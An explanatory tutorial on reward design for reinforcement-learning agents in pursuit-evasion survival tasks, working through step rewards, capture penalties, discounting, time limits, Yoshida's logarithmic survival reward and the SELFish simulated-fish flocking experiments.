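# Reward design for agents that learn to avoid capture: step rewards, capture penalties and time limits

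## What a survival task is and how an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after every action, calculated with a formula that the designer wrote. In a survival task, the agent has to put off some bad event for as long as it can. For example, a simulated fish keeps away from a shark, a drone dodges other drones that carry nets, or a walking robot stays on its feet.

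The usual reward for a survival task has two parts. The step reward is a small positive number given for each step the agent survives, and the capture penalty is a large negative number given once, when the pursuer catches the agent. What the agent learns depends on the sizes of these two numbers, any other reward terms the designer adds, when episodes end, and how well training goes.

### An evader, a pursuer and an arena

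In a simple survival task, two dots, a pursuer and an evader, move around a flat arena. The pursuer tries to touch the evader, which tries to get away. Both move a short distance at each time step. One run of the chase, called an episode, ends when the pursuer touches the evader or when a fixed number of steps, the time limit, has passed. Both dots then return to starting positions and the next episode begins.

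*Aquarium* (Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues, 2024) simulates a version of this scene with fish and sharks. The animals swim on a surface whose edges wrap around, so a fish that leaves on the right comes back on the left. A shark captures a fish when the circles around their bodies overlap. Many researchers build this kind of software to follow the pattern that *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes. A reset command starts an episode, and a step command carries out one action and returns a reward and a new observation. The software labels the ending as a termination if something in the task caused it, such as capture, or as a truncation if a time limit cut the episode off.

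The state is everything in the scene that affects what happens next. In the chase, it is the positions and motion of the two dots. The agent often sees only part of the state; a fish, for instance, may perceive only its nearest neighbours. An action is a move the agent can make, such as swimming in one of eight compass directions. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A person could write a simple policy by hand, such as "always turn directly away from the pursuer". A learned policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action.

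The reward on a single step might be +1 if the evader is still free and −100 if the pursuer has just caught it. Training adjusts the agent's behavior to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, the setting Kölle and colleagues used, a capture 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as a capture now. With γ = 0.95 it counts less than 1% as much, so an evader trained that way has almost no reason to avoid it yet.

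The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows a given policy. An evader may receive +1 on the current step whether it is in a corner with the pursuer closing in or alone in open space, but the cornered state has a much lower value.

### Trying, estimating, shifting

An untrained evader moves more or less at random, and the pursuer soon catches it. During training, it plays many episodes, and the learning algorithm adjusts the evader's policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

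Q-learning is the easiest method to follow by hand. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, holding the current estimate of the return that follows from taking that action in that state. After each move it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the table entry for "go left" is 5.0, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.95. The evader goes left, earns 0.1, and lands in a state whose best entry is 6.0. The target is 0.1 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 5.8, and the entry rises to 5.24. If the pursuer had instead caught the evader there, with a penalty of −10, there would be no later reward, so the target would be −10 and the entry would fall to 0.5.

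Bootstrapping means using the table's own estimate for s′ in place of rewards the agent has not yet seen. As a result, the effect of a capture spreads backward over repeated visits. The first capture lowers only the entry for the last move, a later visit lowers the entry for the move before that, and so on. Jueng (2026) reports in *Q-Learning Lab*, a browser tool for teaching the method, that this backward flow confuses undergraduates most. The agent must also make some moves that look inferior, since it can't otherwise correct a wrong estimate. By default, Jueng's tool picks 30% of moves at random.

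A chase in continuous space has far too many states for a table. Kölle and colleagues, like several other groups that train evaders, use proximal policy optimization (PPO). One network holds the policy and another estimates values. PPO makes the moves in an episode slightly more probable when they turn out better than the value network predicted, and slightly less probable when they turn out worse.

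### Why a reward that comes only at capture is hard to learn from

Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero on nearly every step, and dense when the agent receives informative feedback much of the time. Suppose an evader's only reward is −1 at capture, with no discounting. If the pursuer catches it in every episode early in training, it scores −1 whether it lasts 10 steps or 200, so it has no incentive to last longer. Discounting helps because it makes a later penalty smaller. But the agent still has to learn from a single reward after hundreds of moves, most of which had little to do with the capture.

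Delayed rewards may slow learning less than early attempts that end far from any reward. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a simplified model of an agent learning to reach a moving target, the opposite of avoiding capture. The agent chooses a series of velocities, and most of its reward depends on how close to the target it finishes. When its first attempts miss by a long way, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance from the target. By their formula, starting four target-radii away instead of three makes learning more than ten times as slow. Dividing the episode into more steps, so that each reward covers more actions, hardly changes how long the agent takes to learn to reach the target. It learns to reach the target before it learns to take a straighter path.

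A beginner evader receives the capture penalty late but often, and it rarely manages a long escape. If the result carries over, the hard part of a survival task is stumbling on the first decent escape. That is far from certain, because the agent in the model commits to all its moves in advance and the target does not react to it.

A step reward arrives at every step, but it gives an evader little information about individual moves because it is the same after a good move as after a bad one. Good and bad play differ only in how many step rewards the evader collects before capture. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) measures reward density as the share of transitions (moves from one state to the next) that give more than the base reward, the amount most transitions give. Under this definition, the evader's step reward is the base reward, so it does not increase reward density. *Zero-Incentive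 Dynamics* also argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

### The standard design and its alternatives

The designs in common use are these:

- Step reward plus capture penalty, the standard design. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an evading drone +0.04 per step and −10 for capture, along with several smaller terms. Without discounting, 250 steps of survival offset one capture.
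- Capture penalty only. The prey in *Smart Walkers in Discrete Space* (2026) scores −1 when the predator hits it.
- Step reward only. Capture costs the evader nothing except the rewards it would have gone on to collect.
- Distance reward, an extra payment for keeping away from the pursuer. In *Pursuit-Evasion for Car-like Robots with Sensor Constraints* (2024) the pursuer pays on each step for the time and for its distance from the evader. The game is zero-sum, so the evader gains both amounts.
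- Time penalty, a fixed negative reward for each step. It suits a pursuer, which ought to hurry, and Gavin and Bronz charge their pursuers the same 0.04 per step that the evader earns.

A distance reward is a shaping reward, which a designer adds to guide learning even though distance is not the goal. Designers disagree about whether to use one. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends distance terms as a reasonable answer to sparse rewards, but warns that they can create artificial local optima (policies that no small change improves, though better ones exist) or bias the agent toward inferior strategies. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) deliberately omits distance from the evader's reward so that the evader learns from the survival and capture terms alone.

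*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared three reward schemes for an escape policy in simulated dogfights. The first used only penalties: −2 when an opponent destroys the aircraft, −2 for shooting down a friend and −5 for leaving the map. The second added 0.1 for each step spent more than 13 km from opponents and subtracted 0.1 for each step within 6 km. The third also tied these distance rewards and penalties to speed. The penalty-only aircraft survived slightly longer in training than the others, and the speed version suffered the most defeats in evaluation. The paper's explanation is that an aircraft can collect enough distance rewards to finish with a positive total even if it is destroyed, since 20 steps beyond 13 km cancel the −2 penalty. This can't fully explain the result, because a destroyed aircraft also loses every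 distance reward it would have earned later. The paper also reports that the faster aircraft flew off the map more often, which seems to explain more.

The ranking was different in a simulated computer network, where Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, trained a defender against an attacker that spreads from machine to machine. They compared +1 for each step that ended with no machine compromised, −1 for each step that ended with all of them compromised, and a dense penalty of −1 per compromised machine per step. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, the positive reward led to an average score of −0.90 on a common measure, which was the best possible value. The dense penalty led to an average of −7.68, and the penalty for total compromise led to −19.72.

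The positive reward no longer did best in one setting, where the attacker moved second and the defender could only scan and repair. A step could then end clean only when the attacker was idle, which happened about one step in ten. This made the +1 rare, and the dense penalty did better on networks of ten machines or more. How sparse a reward is therefore depends partly on what the agent can do.

Both experiments show that the choice of reward can matter a great deal, even when every candidate seems like a reasonable way to express "stay safe". Neither directly compares a plain step reward with a plain capture penalty, because the dogfight experiment added rewards for distance and speed, and in the network experiment a compromise did not end the episode.

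### A bad reward or bad training

A trained evader may behave badly for one of two reasons. Its behaviour may be optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return under the current reward, in which case the designer has to change the reward. Or training may have failed to find a policy with a higher return. Changing the reward may not address this problem, and the remedy may be more exploration or a better algorithm.

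Jueng shows both on the same grid by changing one number. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal, eight steps away in the opposite corner, gives a reward of +10. Each ordinary step gives −0.1, and entering either of two pits gives −10 and ends the episode. When Jueng changed the pit penalty to a reward of +5, the agent learned to walk into a pit in all ten training runs. The same happened in all ten runs with a reward of +20.

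The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, and that policy differs between the two cases. With the pit at +5, walking to the goal is worth 6.38 from the start, while walking into a pit is worth only about 4.0. The agent learned the worse route because the pit is nearer and falling in ends the episode, so it seldom got far enough to discover the goal. With the pit at +20, the pit route is worth 16.86 and is the best policy. The best route switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward.

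In most chases nobody can compute the optimal policy, but a learned policy is not optimal if a simple hand-written one earns a higher return under the same reward. Kölle and colleagues' learned fish policy was not optimal by this test, because it scored below fish that just turned away from the shark. A learned policy that beats every hand-written one may still be far from optimal.

### The connection to AI alignment

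AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Designers try to express their intention as a numerical reward function, but *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this function typically leaves out some of what they value. Agents also end up in situations the designers did not have in mind when they wrote it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how, even with a correct reward, an agent can do well in training and then pursue a different goal in unfamiliar situations, because both goals called for the same behaviour in training.

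For most things people want from an AI system, it is hard to tell whether the reward matches the intention. This is easier for survival, because we can count the steps before capture and compare them with the return. In a small enough arena, we can also work out exactly which policy the reward favours.

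## A small chase worked out by hand

This example uses the earlier chase between two dots, with only a step reward r and a capture penalty P, and no time limit for now. The return from an episode then depends only on the survival time T, the number of steps before capture.

### The return as a function of survival time

The evader collects r on steps 0, 1, and so on up to T − 1. With discounting, these rewards add up to

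r (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = r (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

The penalty arrives on step T and adds −γ^T P. Collecting the terms with γ^T in them gives

return = r/(1−γ) − γ^T (r/(1−γ) + P)

The first part, r/(1−γ), is what an evader would earn by surviving forever. The second part is the loss from capture, which is the penalty plus all the step rewards the evader would otherwise have collected, discounted back from the moment of capture.

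The drone study *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* gives realistic values of r = 0.025, P = 10 and γ = 0.998. Then r/(1−γ) is 12.5, and the return is 12.5 − 22.5 γ^T. This gives −10 for immediate capture, about −5.9 for capture after 100 steps, about 4.2 after 500 steps, and 12.5 if the agent is never caught.

In most chases T varies between episodes, so a policy's score is its expected return, 12.5 − 22.5 E[γ^T], where E is the average over episodes. Only E[γ^T] depends on the policy. Raising P from 10 to 1,000 changes the 22.5 to 1,012.5, which makes the differences between policies larger but doesn't change their ranking. For any non-negative r and P that are not both zero, the best policy is the one with the lowest E[γ^T].

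A step reward alone, a capture penalty alone and any mixture of the two therefore have the same optimal policy. If a designer finds an evader too reckless, multiplying the capture penalty by ten won't change the optimal policy, but changing γ might.

The learned policy can still differ. Suppose a Q-learning table starts with every entry at zero. With only a capture penalty, all true values are zero or negative, so an untried move looks at least as good as those the agent has tried, and the agent goes on to try the alternatives. With only a step reward, all true values are zero or positive. An untried move then looks worse than one that has already led to a reward, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it did first, apart from its random moves.

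The same equivalence follows from a theorem about reward shaping that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 and that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Let Φ, called the potential, be a function of the state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′ does not change which policies are optimal. In tasks that end, setting Φ to zero at every terminal state is enough for this to hold.

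Let Φ be r/(1−γ) while the evader is free and zero once the pursuer has caught it. On an ordinary step, the added term is −r, which cancels the step reward. On the capture step, it is −r/(1−γ). The only reward left is a capture penalty of P + r/(1−γ), which is 22.5 with the drone numbers.

### Discounting as a random deadline

E[γ^T] is the probability that the interaction lasts until time T if it can end at random at each step. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2021) describes how a decision problem with discounting is equivalent to one that lasts for a random, finite time. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a discount factor of γ corresponds to a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

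Suppose a clock has a 1-in-500 chance of ending the chase at each step, which corresponds to γ = 0.998. The chance that it has not done so after T steps is γ^T, so E[γ^T] is the probability that the pursuer catches the evader before the clock ends the chase. The best policy is therefore the one most likely to leave the evader free when the clock ends the chase.

With the clock running, the expected number of step rewards is (1 − E[γ^T])/(1−γ), which is 500 times the probability that the evader is free when the clock stops. Any increase in a policy's average number of steps therefore comes with a proportional reduction in its chance of capture. The ratio of P to r drops out because the designer doesn't have to trade more steps against a lower chance of capture.

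An agent with another task besides survival faces a trade-off between the two. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this case. The agent maximises its task reward on condition that its probability of being alive at a random decision time stays above a chosen threshold. The usual way to handle such a condition is to give it a weight, called a multiplier. For any fixed multiplier η, which the paper calls a survival bonus, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which η is added to the reward on each step, weighted by the probability of having survived so far. The size of the step reward matters here because it determines how much task reward the agent will give up to survive.

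### Why the evader avoids gambles

As T grows, −γ^T rises more and more slowly. With the drone numbers, surviving from step 0 to step 100 adds 4.1 to the return, while surviving from step 500 to step 600 adds only 1.5. The function is therefore concave, and an agent that maximises its average is risk-averse, meaning it accepts a somewhat shorter average survival time if that time is more certain.

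For example, suppose one policy always lasts exactly 450 steps. Another lasts 1,000 steps half the time and fails immediately the other half, for an average of 500. E[γ^T] is 0.41 for the first policy and 0.57 for the second. The lower value is better, so the first policy is better even though it lasts fewer steps on average.

This effect can be measured in steps using a policy's certainty equivalent, the fixed survival time that would score the same. Here the certainty equivalent is ln E[γ^T] / ln γ, which is 283 for the gamble between 0 and 1,000 steps. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, study this formula and a wider family that includes it. In economics it describes constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that adding the same delay to both options never changes the choice between them. The coefficient of risk aversion is −ln γ, about 0.002 per step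 for γ = 0.998.

When survival times follow a bell curve, the certainty equivalent is the average minus half the coefficient times the variance. A standard deviation of 100 steps then lowers it by about 10 steps, and one of 200 steps lowers it by about 40. The evader is therefore nearly indifferent to small variations in survival time, and only large ones matter much.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a deterministic task, where every episode under a given policy runs the same way, discounted and undiscounted returns rank policies identically if every step earns the same positive reward r and the value assigned to the ending is below r/(1−γ). A capture penalty is negative, so it always meets the condition on the ending. When outcomes depend on chance, the two rankings can differ,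 as they do for the sure 450 steps and the gamble averaging 500.

Economists apply the same mathematics to prizes, with the sign reversed. An agent that discounts a fixed prize is risk-seeking about when the prize arrives, because γ^T is convex in T. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction on people with real incentives, and almost all of them violated it. An experiment on prizes can't settle how people would want an evader to treat capture, but it gives a reason not to assume that discounting reproduces human attitudes to risky timing. Designers mostly discount to keep training stable, but discounting also makes the evader risk-averse about when it is captured.

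### A time limit brings the ratio back

The equivalence fails if the chase has a fixed deadline. Suppose there is no discounting and every episode stops after H steps. The evader earns r for each step up to capture or the limit, and loses P only if the pursuer catches it before the limit:

expected return = r · E[min(T, H)] − P · Pr(T < H)

The expected return now depends separately on average survival time and the probability of capture, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other. The ratio P/r is the number of survival steps needed to offset one capture penalty. At r = 0.025 and P = 10, it is 400 steps.

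This example compares two policies under a limit of 500 steps, the same as in the drone study (10 seconds at 50 decisions per second). Under policy A, the pursuer always catches the evader at step 450. Under policy B, the evader tries a risky manoeuvre at the start. With probability 0.3 the manoeuvre fails and the pursuer catches the evader immediately; otherwise the evader lasts all 500 steps.

A scores 450 × 0.025 − P, or 11.25 − P. B scores 0.7 × 500 × 0.025 − 0.3P, or 8.75 − 0.3P. With no penalty, A scores higher because it survives 450 steps on average against 350 for B. But A receives the penalty in every episode and B in only three out of ten, so the gap narrows as P grows. They tie when 2.5 = 0.7P, at P of about 3.57. At P = 10, A scores 1.25 and B scores 5.75.

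Whether A or B is better depends on what the evader is for. A is better if the aim is to delay the pursuer as long as possible, but useless if the aim is to escape, because it never does. Under a time limit, the designer chooses between these aims by setting P/r, even if unintentionally.

The time limit also changes the evader's attitude to risk. The return rises linearly with T until just before step 500, then jumps by P. The evader is therefore risk-neutral when all its possible gambles end well before the limit. If it would otherwise be caught at step 450, it has a reason to gamble on reaching step 500, and a larger penalty makes that gamble worthwhile at worse odds.

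Now suppose there is no time limit, γ is again 0.998, and B's evader is never caught if its opening manoeuvre succeeds. For A, E[γ^T] is 0.998^450, or about 0.41. For B it is 0.30, because immediate capture contributes 1 with probability 0.3 and permanent escape contributes nothing. B is therefore better for every P, including zero.

| Setting | Penalty P | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|---|
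| Limit of 500 steps, no discounting | 0 | 11.25 | 8.75 |
| Limit of 500 steps, no discounting | 10 | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| No limit, γ = 0.998 | 0 | 7.42 | 8.75 |
| No limit, γ = 0.998 | 10 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| Limit of 500 steps, γ = 0.998, no reward after the limit | 0 | 7.42 | 5.53 |
| Limit of 500 steps, γ = 0.998, no reward after the limit | 10 | 3.36 | 2.53 |

(B has the same scores in the first two settings because 1/(1 − 0.998) happens to equal the 500-step limit.)

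Without a time limit, B's advantage depends on how long its survivors stay free and on the discount factor. If the pursuer eventually catches the survivors too, they have to last at least 942 steps for B to stay ahead of A. If γ is below about 0.9973, capture at step 450 is discounted so heavily that A wins, again for every P. With γ = 0.99, A's E[γ^T] is only 0.01. In this setting, no capture penalty can switch the evader from one policy to the other, so a designer who wants to do that has to change γ.

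The last two rows combine discounting with the time limit and count no rewards after step 500. This leaves out the rewards B's survivors would have collected later, so B scores higher than A only if the penalty is above about 17.8. At the drone study's penalty of 10, A would score higher. The study avoids this by treating a timeout as a truncation and adding an estimate of the later rewards, which brings its objective closer to the case without a limit, to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

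### A penalty with no discounting

The equivalence also fails for a capture penalty alone, with no discounting or time limit. If the pursuer is certain to catch the evader eventually, every policy scores −P. Being caught after 10 steps scores the same as being caught after 10,000, so the evader has no reason to delay capture.

If permanent escape is possible, the penalty still favours policies that escape more often, but the score doesn't depend on how soon the other episodes end. Discounting gives the evader a reason to delay, though a weak one when γ is very close to 1. With P = 10 and γ = 0.998, capture at step 200 scores 3.1 more than capture at step 10. With γ = 0.9999 the difference is only 0.19, which random variation between episodes could easily hide during training.

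A positive step reward r fixes the problem. If capture is certain and there is no discounting, an episode that lasts T steps has a return of rT − P, where P is the capture penalty. P is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the longest average survival time.

### When survival costs more than capture

So far each step has been worth something or nothing. In practice designers often subtract other amounts, such as a time penalty or a charge for energy, and the total for a step can turn negative. Let c be this net cost per step. Putting −c in place of r in the return formula gives

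return = −c/(1−γ) + γ^T (c/(1−γ) − P)

If c/(1−γ) is greater than P, the bracket is positive and the return falls with every step the evader survives. Immediate capture gives a return of −P and surviving forever gives −c/(1−γ), which is lower, so the best policy is to run into the pursuer as fast as possible.

With P = 10 and γ = 0.998, immediate capture scores better than surviving forever once the net cost c passes 0.02 per step. At c = 0.03, surviving forever scores −15 and immediate capture scores −10. Lowering γ to 0.99 raises the score for surviving forever to −3, so the agent keeps running because it gives less weight to future costs. Without discounting or a time limit, the cost of surviving forever is unbounded, so no finite capture penalty is large enough to make surviving the better option.

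For deterministic tasks, Yin and colleagues find the same threshold. They recommend lowering the value of the ending when step rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids it, and raising it when step rewards are negative and the agent should finish. That advice suits tasks where the ending is the goal. An evader whose net reward per step is negative needs the opposite, either a larger capture penalty or a smaller step penalty. If the rewards also vary from step to step, the capture penalty has to outweigh that variation too.

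### Yoshida's logarithmic reward

In all these cases the designer picks r and P by hand. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objected that such rewards do not guarantee that the resulting behaviour is survival, and tried to derive a reward from the goal of maximising the probability of staying alive through a given number of steps.

The derivation starts from the probability p(s) that an agent in state s survives the next step. The probability of surviving a particular sequence of states is the product of their p(s) values. A policy's survival probability is the average of that product over all the sequences the policy might produce. Reinforcement learning can't use this directly, because it maximises the average of a sum, not of a product.

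Logarithms turn products into sums, so if the reward on each step is log p(s), the return along one trajectory is the logarithm of its survival probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return. But the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. An agent trained on Yoshida's reward therefore maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall survival probability, and raising that bound does not always raise the probability.

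Yoshida derives the bound with a variational method, which introduces a second probability distribution over courses of events. This splits the log survival probability into the bound and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. The method alternates between adjusting the second distribution to raise the bound and updating the policy to match that distribution. After each update, the bound equals the expected sum of log p(s). The gap between the bound and the log survival probability is then the divergence between the distribution of all courses the policy produces and the distribution of only those the agent survives. This gap is zero when every course is equally dangerous.

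The bound can mislead. Suppose one policy always leads to a course with a 50% chance of survival. Another leads half the time to a course with a 90% chance and half the time to one with a 20% chance, so it survives 55% of the time overall. The average logarithms of these chances are −0.69 and −0.86, so the logarithmic reward favours the first policy, even though it survives less often. Like discounting, the logarithmic reward makes the agent risk-averse, but about how dangerous an episode is rather than how long it lasts.

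The reward also requires p(s) to be above zero everywhere, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In a chase where contact means certain capture, the designer would have to soften the rule, for instance by letting the chance of capture rise gradually as the pursuer approaches. The agent must also have access to p(s), which most simulated chases don't provide.

### The three-by-three grid

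Yoshida tested the reward on an agent in a 3-by-3 grid with one food object and one poisonous object. On each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or eats. Its battery starts at 60 out of 100, loses 1 per step and gains 5 from food. The chance of surviving a step is exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the battery level, and poison halves this chance. Without poison, the agent is in no danger at 60 but has about a 10% chance of dying per step at 50 or 70, so overeating is as dangerous as hunger. An agent that never ate would typically last only about 13 steps.

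The agent observed its battery level in 20 bands and did not know at first which object was food. It learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that corrects each table entry using the action the agent takes next, and applies part of each correction to the entries for earlier moves. The discount factor was 0.95. After every 1,000 training episodes, Yoshida froze the table and tested it on another 1,000 episodes.

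The agent's median survival time grew during training, while the median for an agent moving at random never exceeded 25 steps. The trained agent kept its battery near 60 and ate more food as training went on, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero. It learned this without a positive reward for eating. The experiment shows that the logarithmic reward can teach survival in a tiny world, but not that it works better than +1 per step, because the only comparison was with random moves. Yoshida acknowledges that another reward might teach the same behaviour faster.

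The experiment also differs from the derivation in when it stops. The derivation adds up log p(s) over a fixed number of steps, but in the experiment an episode ends when the agent dies. Every reward is zero or negative, so dying stops the negative rewards, much as capture does for an evader whose net reward per step is negative. Suppose the agent expects future rewards worth −2 if it lives, and is in no other danger on this step. Eating poison gives a reward of −0.69 now and halves the chance of receiving the −2, for an expected total of −1.69, which is better than the −2 it expects if it avoids the poison.

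The agent in the grid apparently had little reason to do this, because a battery near 60 incurs almost no penalty. Discounting helped too. Without it, an agent with a constant 1% risk of death per step would score about −1.005, and one with a 0.01% risk about −1.00005, although the second would live roughly a hundred times as long. With γ = 0.95, the scores are about −0.17 and −0.002, a difference that training is much more likely to pick up.

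*Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) avoids the lower bound by estimating the survival probability itself. Its survival Q function gives the probability that a patient in a given state survives a stay in intensive care if doctors choose a particular treatment now and follow a given policy afterwards. One computes it backward by multiplying the chance of surviving the next step by the average survival probability from the state that follows. In the example with 50% and 55%, this method would pick the 55% policy.

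A plain capture penalty can do the same. With no step reward, no discounting and a time limit, the expected return is −P · Pr(T < H), so the policy that maximises it is the one most likely to reach the limit. However, this reward is sparse, whereas Yoshida's reflects the danger on every step, including those the agent survives.

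## Simulated fish chased by a predator

Most researchers who simulate prey use a simpler reward than Yoshida's. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hahn, Phan and colleagues gave simulated fish +1 for each step they survived and −1000 when a predator caught them. They used this system, SELFish (Swarm Emergent Learning Fish), to test whether fish rewarded only for their own survival would form a shoal. The trained fish did form one, but fish that followed a one-line rule for fleeing survived longer.

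### The arena and the predator

The SELFish arena is a 40-by-40-unit square whose edges wrap around. The fish and the predator are circles of radius 1, and the predator catches a fish when their centres come within 2 units of each other. The arena has no obstacles, and fish can swim through one another. Every fish moves at a constant speed, so at each step it decides only how far to turn. It observes the distance, direction and heading of the predator and of its nearest neighbours.

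The predator follows fixed rules. It heads for the closest fish unless several are nearby, in which case it picks one of them at random and follows it for a while before choosing again. A fish near others may escape because the predator picks a neighbour instead. Hahn and colleagues built in this weakness so that fish would benefit from grouping. The predator normally swims as fast as the fish, but it also has occasional bursts of speed because a fish could otherwise flee forever in an arena without edges.

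Ten fish shared the arena during training, but only one learned. Each episode ended when the predator caught the learner or after 10,000 steps, and the program then copied the learner's policy to the other nine. In one version, the fish chose among five turning angles using deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. Another version used DDPG, a related method that can choose any angle.

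### How much the penalty matters

With a step reward of 1, the capture penalty of 1,000 equals the reward for 1,000 steps of survival, a tenth of what a fish could earn by lasting the full 10,000. The discount factor was 0.999999, so a reward 10,000 steps away keeps 99% of its value. The return is therefore close to the number of steps survived, minus 1,000 if the predator catches the fish.

In the training arena, the capture penalty hardly affects which policy is best, because almost no fish could avoid it. In later measurements, trained fish survived there for an average of 517 steps. If the risk of capture is steady, the chance of reaching step 10,000 is then far below one in a million. The arena is therefore close to the earlier case of certain capture without discounting, where only average survival time matters. A typical fish finished with a total reward of about −483, which is 517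 for the steps it survived minus the 1,000 penalty, so the negative total does not in itself indicate failure.

### Flocking without a reward for flocking

The trained fish started at random positions and gathered into groups within about 40 steps. Hahn and colleagues compared them with fish that followed two hand-written policies, Boids and TurnAway. In Boids, which Craig Reynolds published in 1987, each fish steers toward its neighbours' average heading, toward their average position, and away from any that are too close. Hahn and colleagues added a fourth rule, a force pushing away from the predator, and tuned the weights of all four for survival. In TurnAway, each fish turns directly away from the predator and ignores the other fish.

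With 40 fish in the arena, the learned policies produced groups similar in number and size to those of Boids, though the fish in them were less well aligned. TurnAway left many more fish outside any group.

Fish that flee the same predator may bunch up without being attracted to one another. To check for this, Hahn and colleagues fixed the predator in place, and the trained fish still gathered as far from it as possible and circled there. This is weak evidence of flocking, because a wrap-around square has only one point farthest from the predator, and fish that only maximized their distance would gather there too. The comparison with TurnAway under a moving predator is more convincing.

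In tests with larger groups, TurnAway's fish survived longer on average than the trained fish or Boids, and the predator caught fewer fish per step overall. Since the return rises with survival time, TurnAway also earned more under the reward used in training.

### Why no fish learned to flee

Hahn and colleagues suggested that the fish were stuck in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If nine fish stay together and the tenth leaves, the predator is more likely to single out the tenth. The learner faced this choice in training because the other nine kept their policies fixed during each episode.

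Hahn and colleagues compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both stayed silent. Similarly, all the fish would live longer if they all fled, but no fish gains by leaving first. They also observed that fish tended to become separated from the group before the predator caught them, which fits the idea that leaving is dangerous.

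A year later, Hahn, Phan and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, tested the explanation by mixing the two kinds of fish. They put ten fish in the original arena, had some follow the learned policy and the rest TurnAway, and averaged survival times over thousands of captures. These are most of their results:

| Swarming fish | Steps a swarming fish survives | Fleeing fish | Steps a fleeing fish survives |
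|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 517 | 0 | – |
| 9 | 561 | 1 | 415 |
| 6 | 612 | 4 | 576 |
| 5 | 619 | 5 | 620 |
| 4 | 614 | 6 | 642 |
| 3 | 610 | 7 | 619 |
| 2 | 598 | 8 | 575 |
| 1 | 582 | 9 | 412 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 183 |

In the conditions the fish trained in, when all ten swarm, a fish that switches to TurnAway cuts its survival time from 517 steps to 415. Swarming is therefore an equilibrium, at least when TurnAway is the only alternative, and the fish are not in a prisoner's dilemma. When all ten flee, they survive only 183 steps on average, about a third as long as when all ten swarm, and any one of them could more than triple its survival time by switching to the learned policy.

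TurnAway does better in conditions the fish had not trained in, such as larger groups in the same arena, or ten fish in an arena 80 units on a side. Much of the surprise in the 2019 result therefore seems to come from testing a policy outside the setting where it was learned. Neither study trained fish in the larger groups or the larger arena, so it is unclear whether fish would have learned to flee there. The two sets of survival times are also not strictly comparable, because captured fish reappeared in the densest part of the swarm in the mixing experiment, whereas new fish appeared at random positions in 2019.

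A mixture of six fleeing and four swarming fish did best, surviving 631 steps on average. SELFish training can't produce this mixture because it copies the learner's policy to every fish, so they all behave the same way. Seven fleeing and three swarming fish form another equilibrium, though a fleeing fish that switched to swarming would lose only five steps, which may be noise.

Comparing a learned policy with a hand-written one is a simple test of optimality only when there is a single learner. With several learners, the best policy for each fish depends on what the others do, so a fair test has to change one fish at a time. Replacing all ten at once shows only what would be better for the group. A larger capture penalty would do little to help more of the group survive, since each fish is already trained to maximise its own survival. Rewarding each fish for the survival of the others, or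 letting the fish learn different policies, would make more sense.

### When captured fish come back

The reward in *Aquarium* follows the SELFish design. However, Kölle and colleagues let captured fish reappear in their experiments and ran every episode for 3,000 steps. A fish therefore collects about the same total in step rewards however it behaves, and undiscounted scores differ almost entirely because of the number of captures. The step reward, which determined the best policy in SELFish, has almost no effect here.

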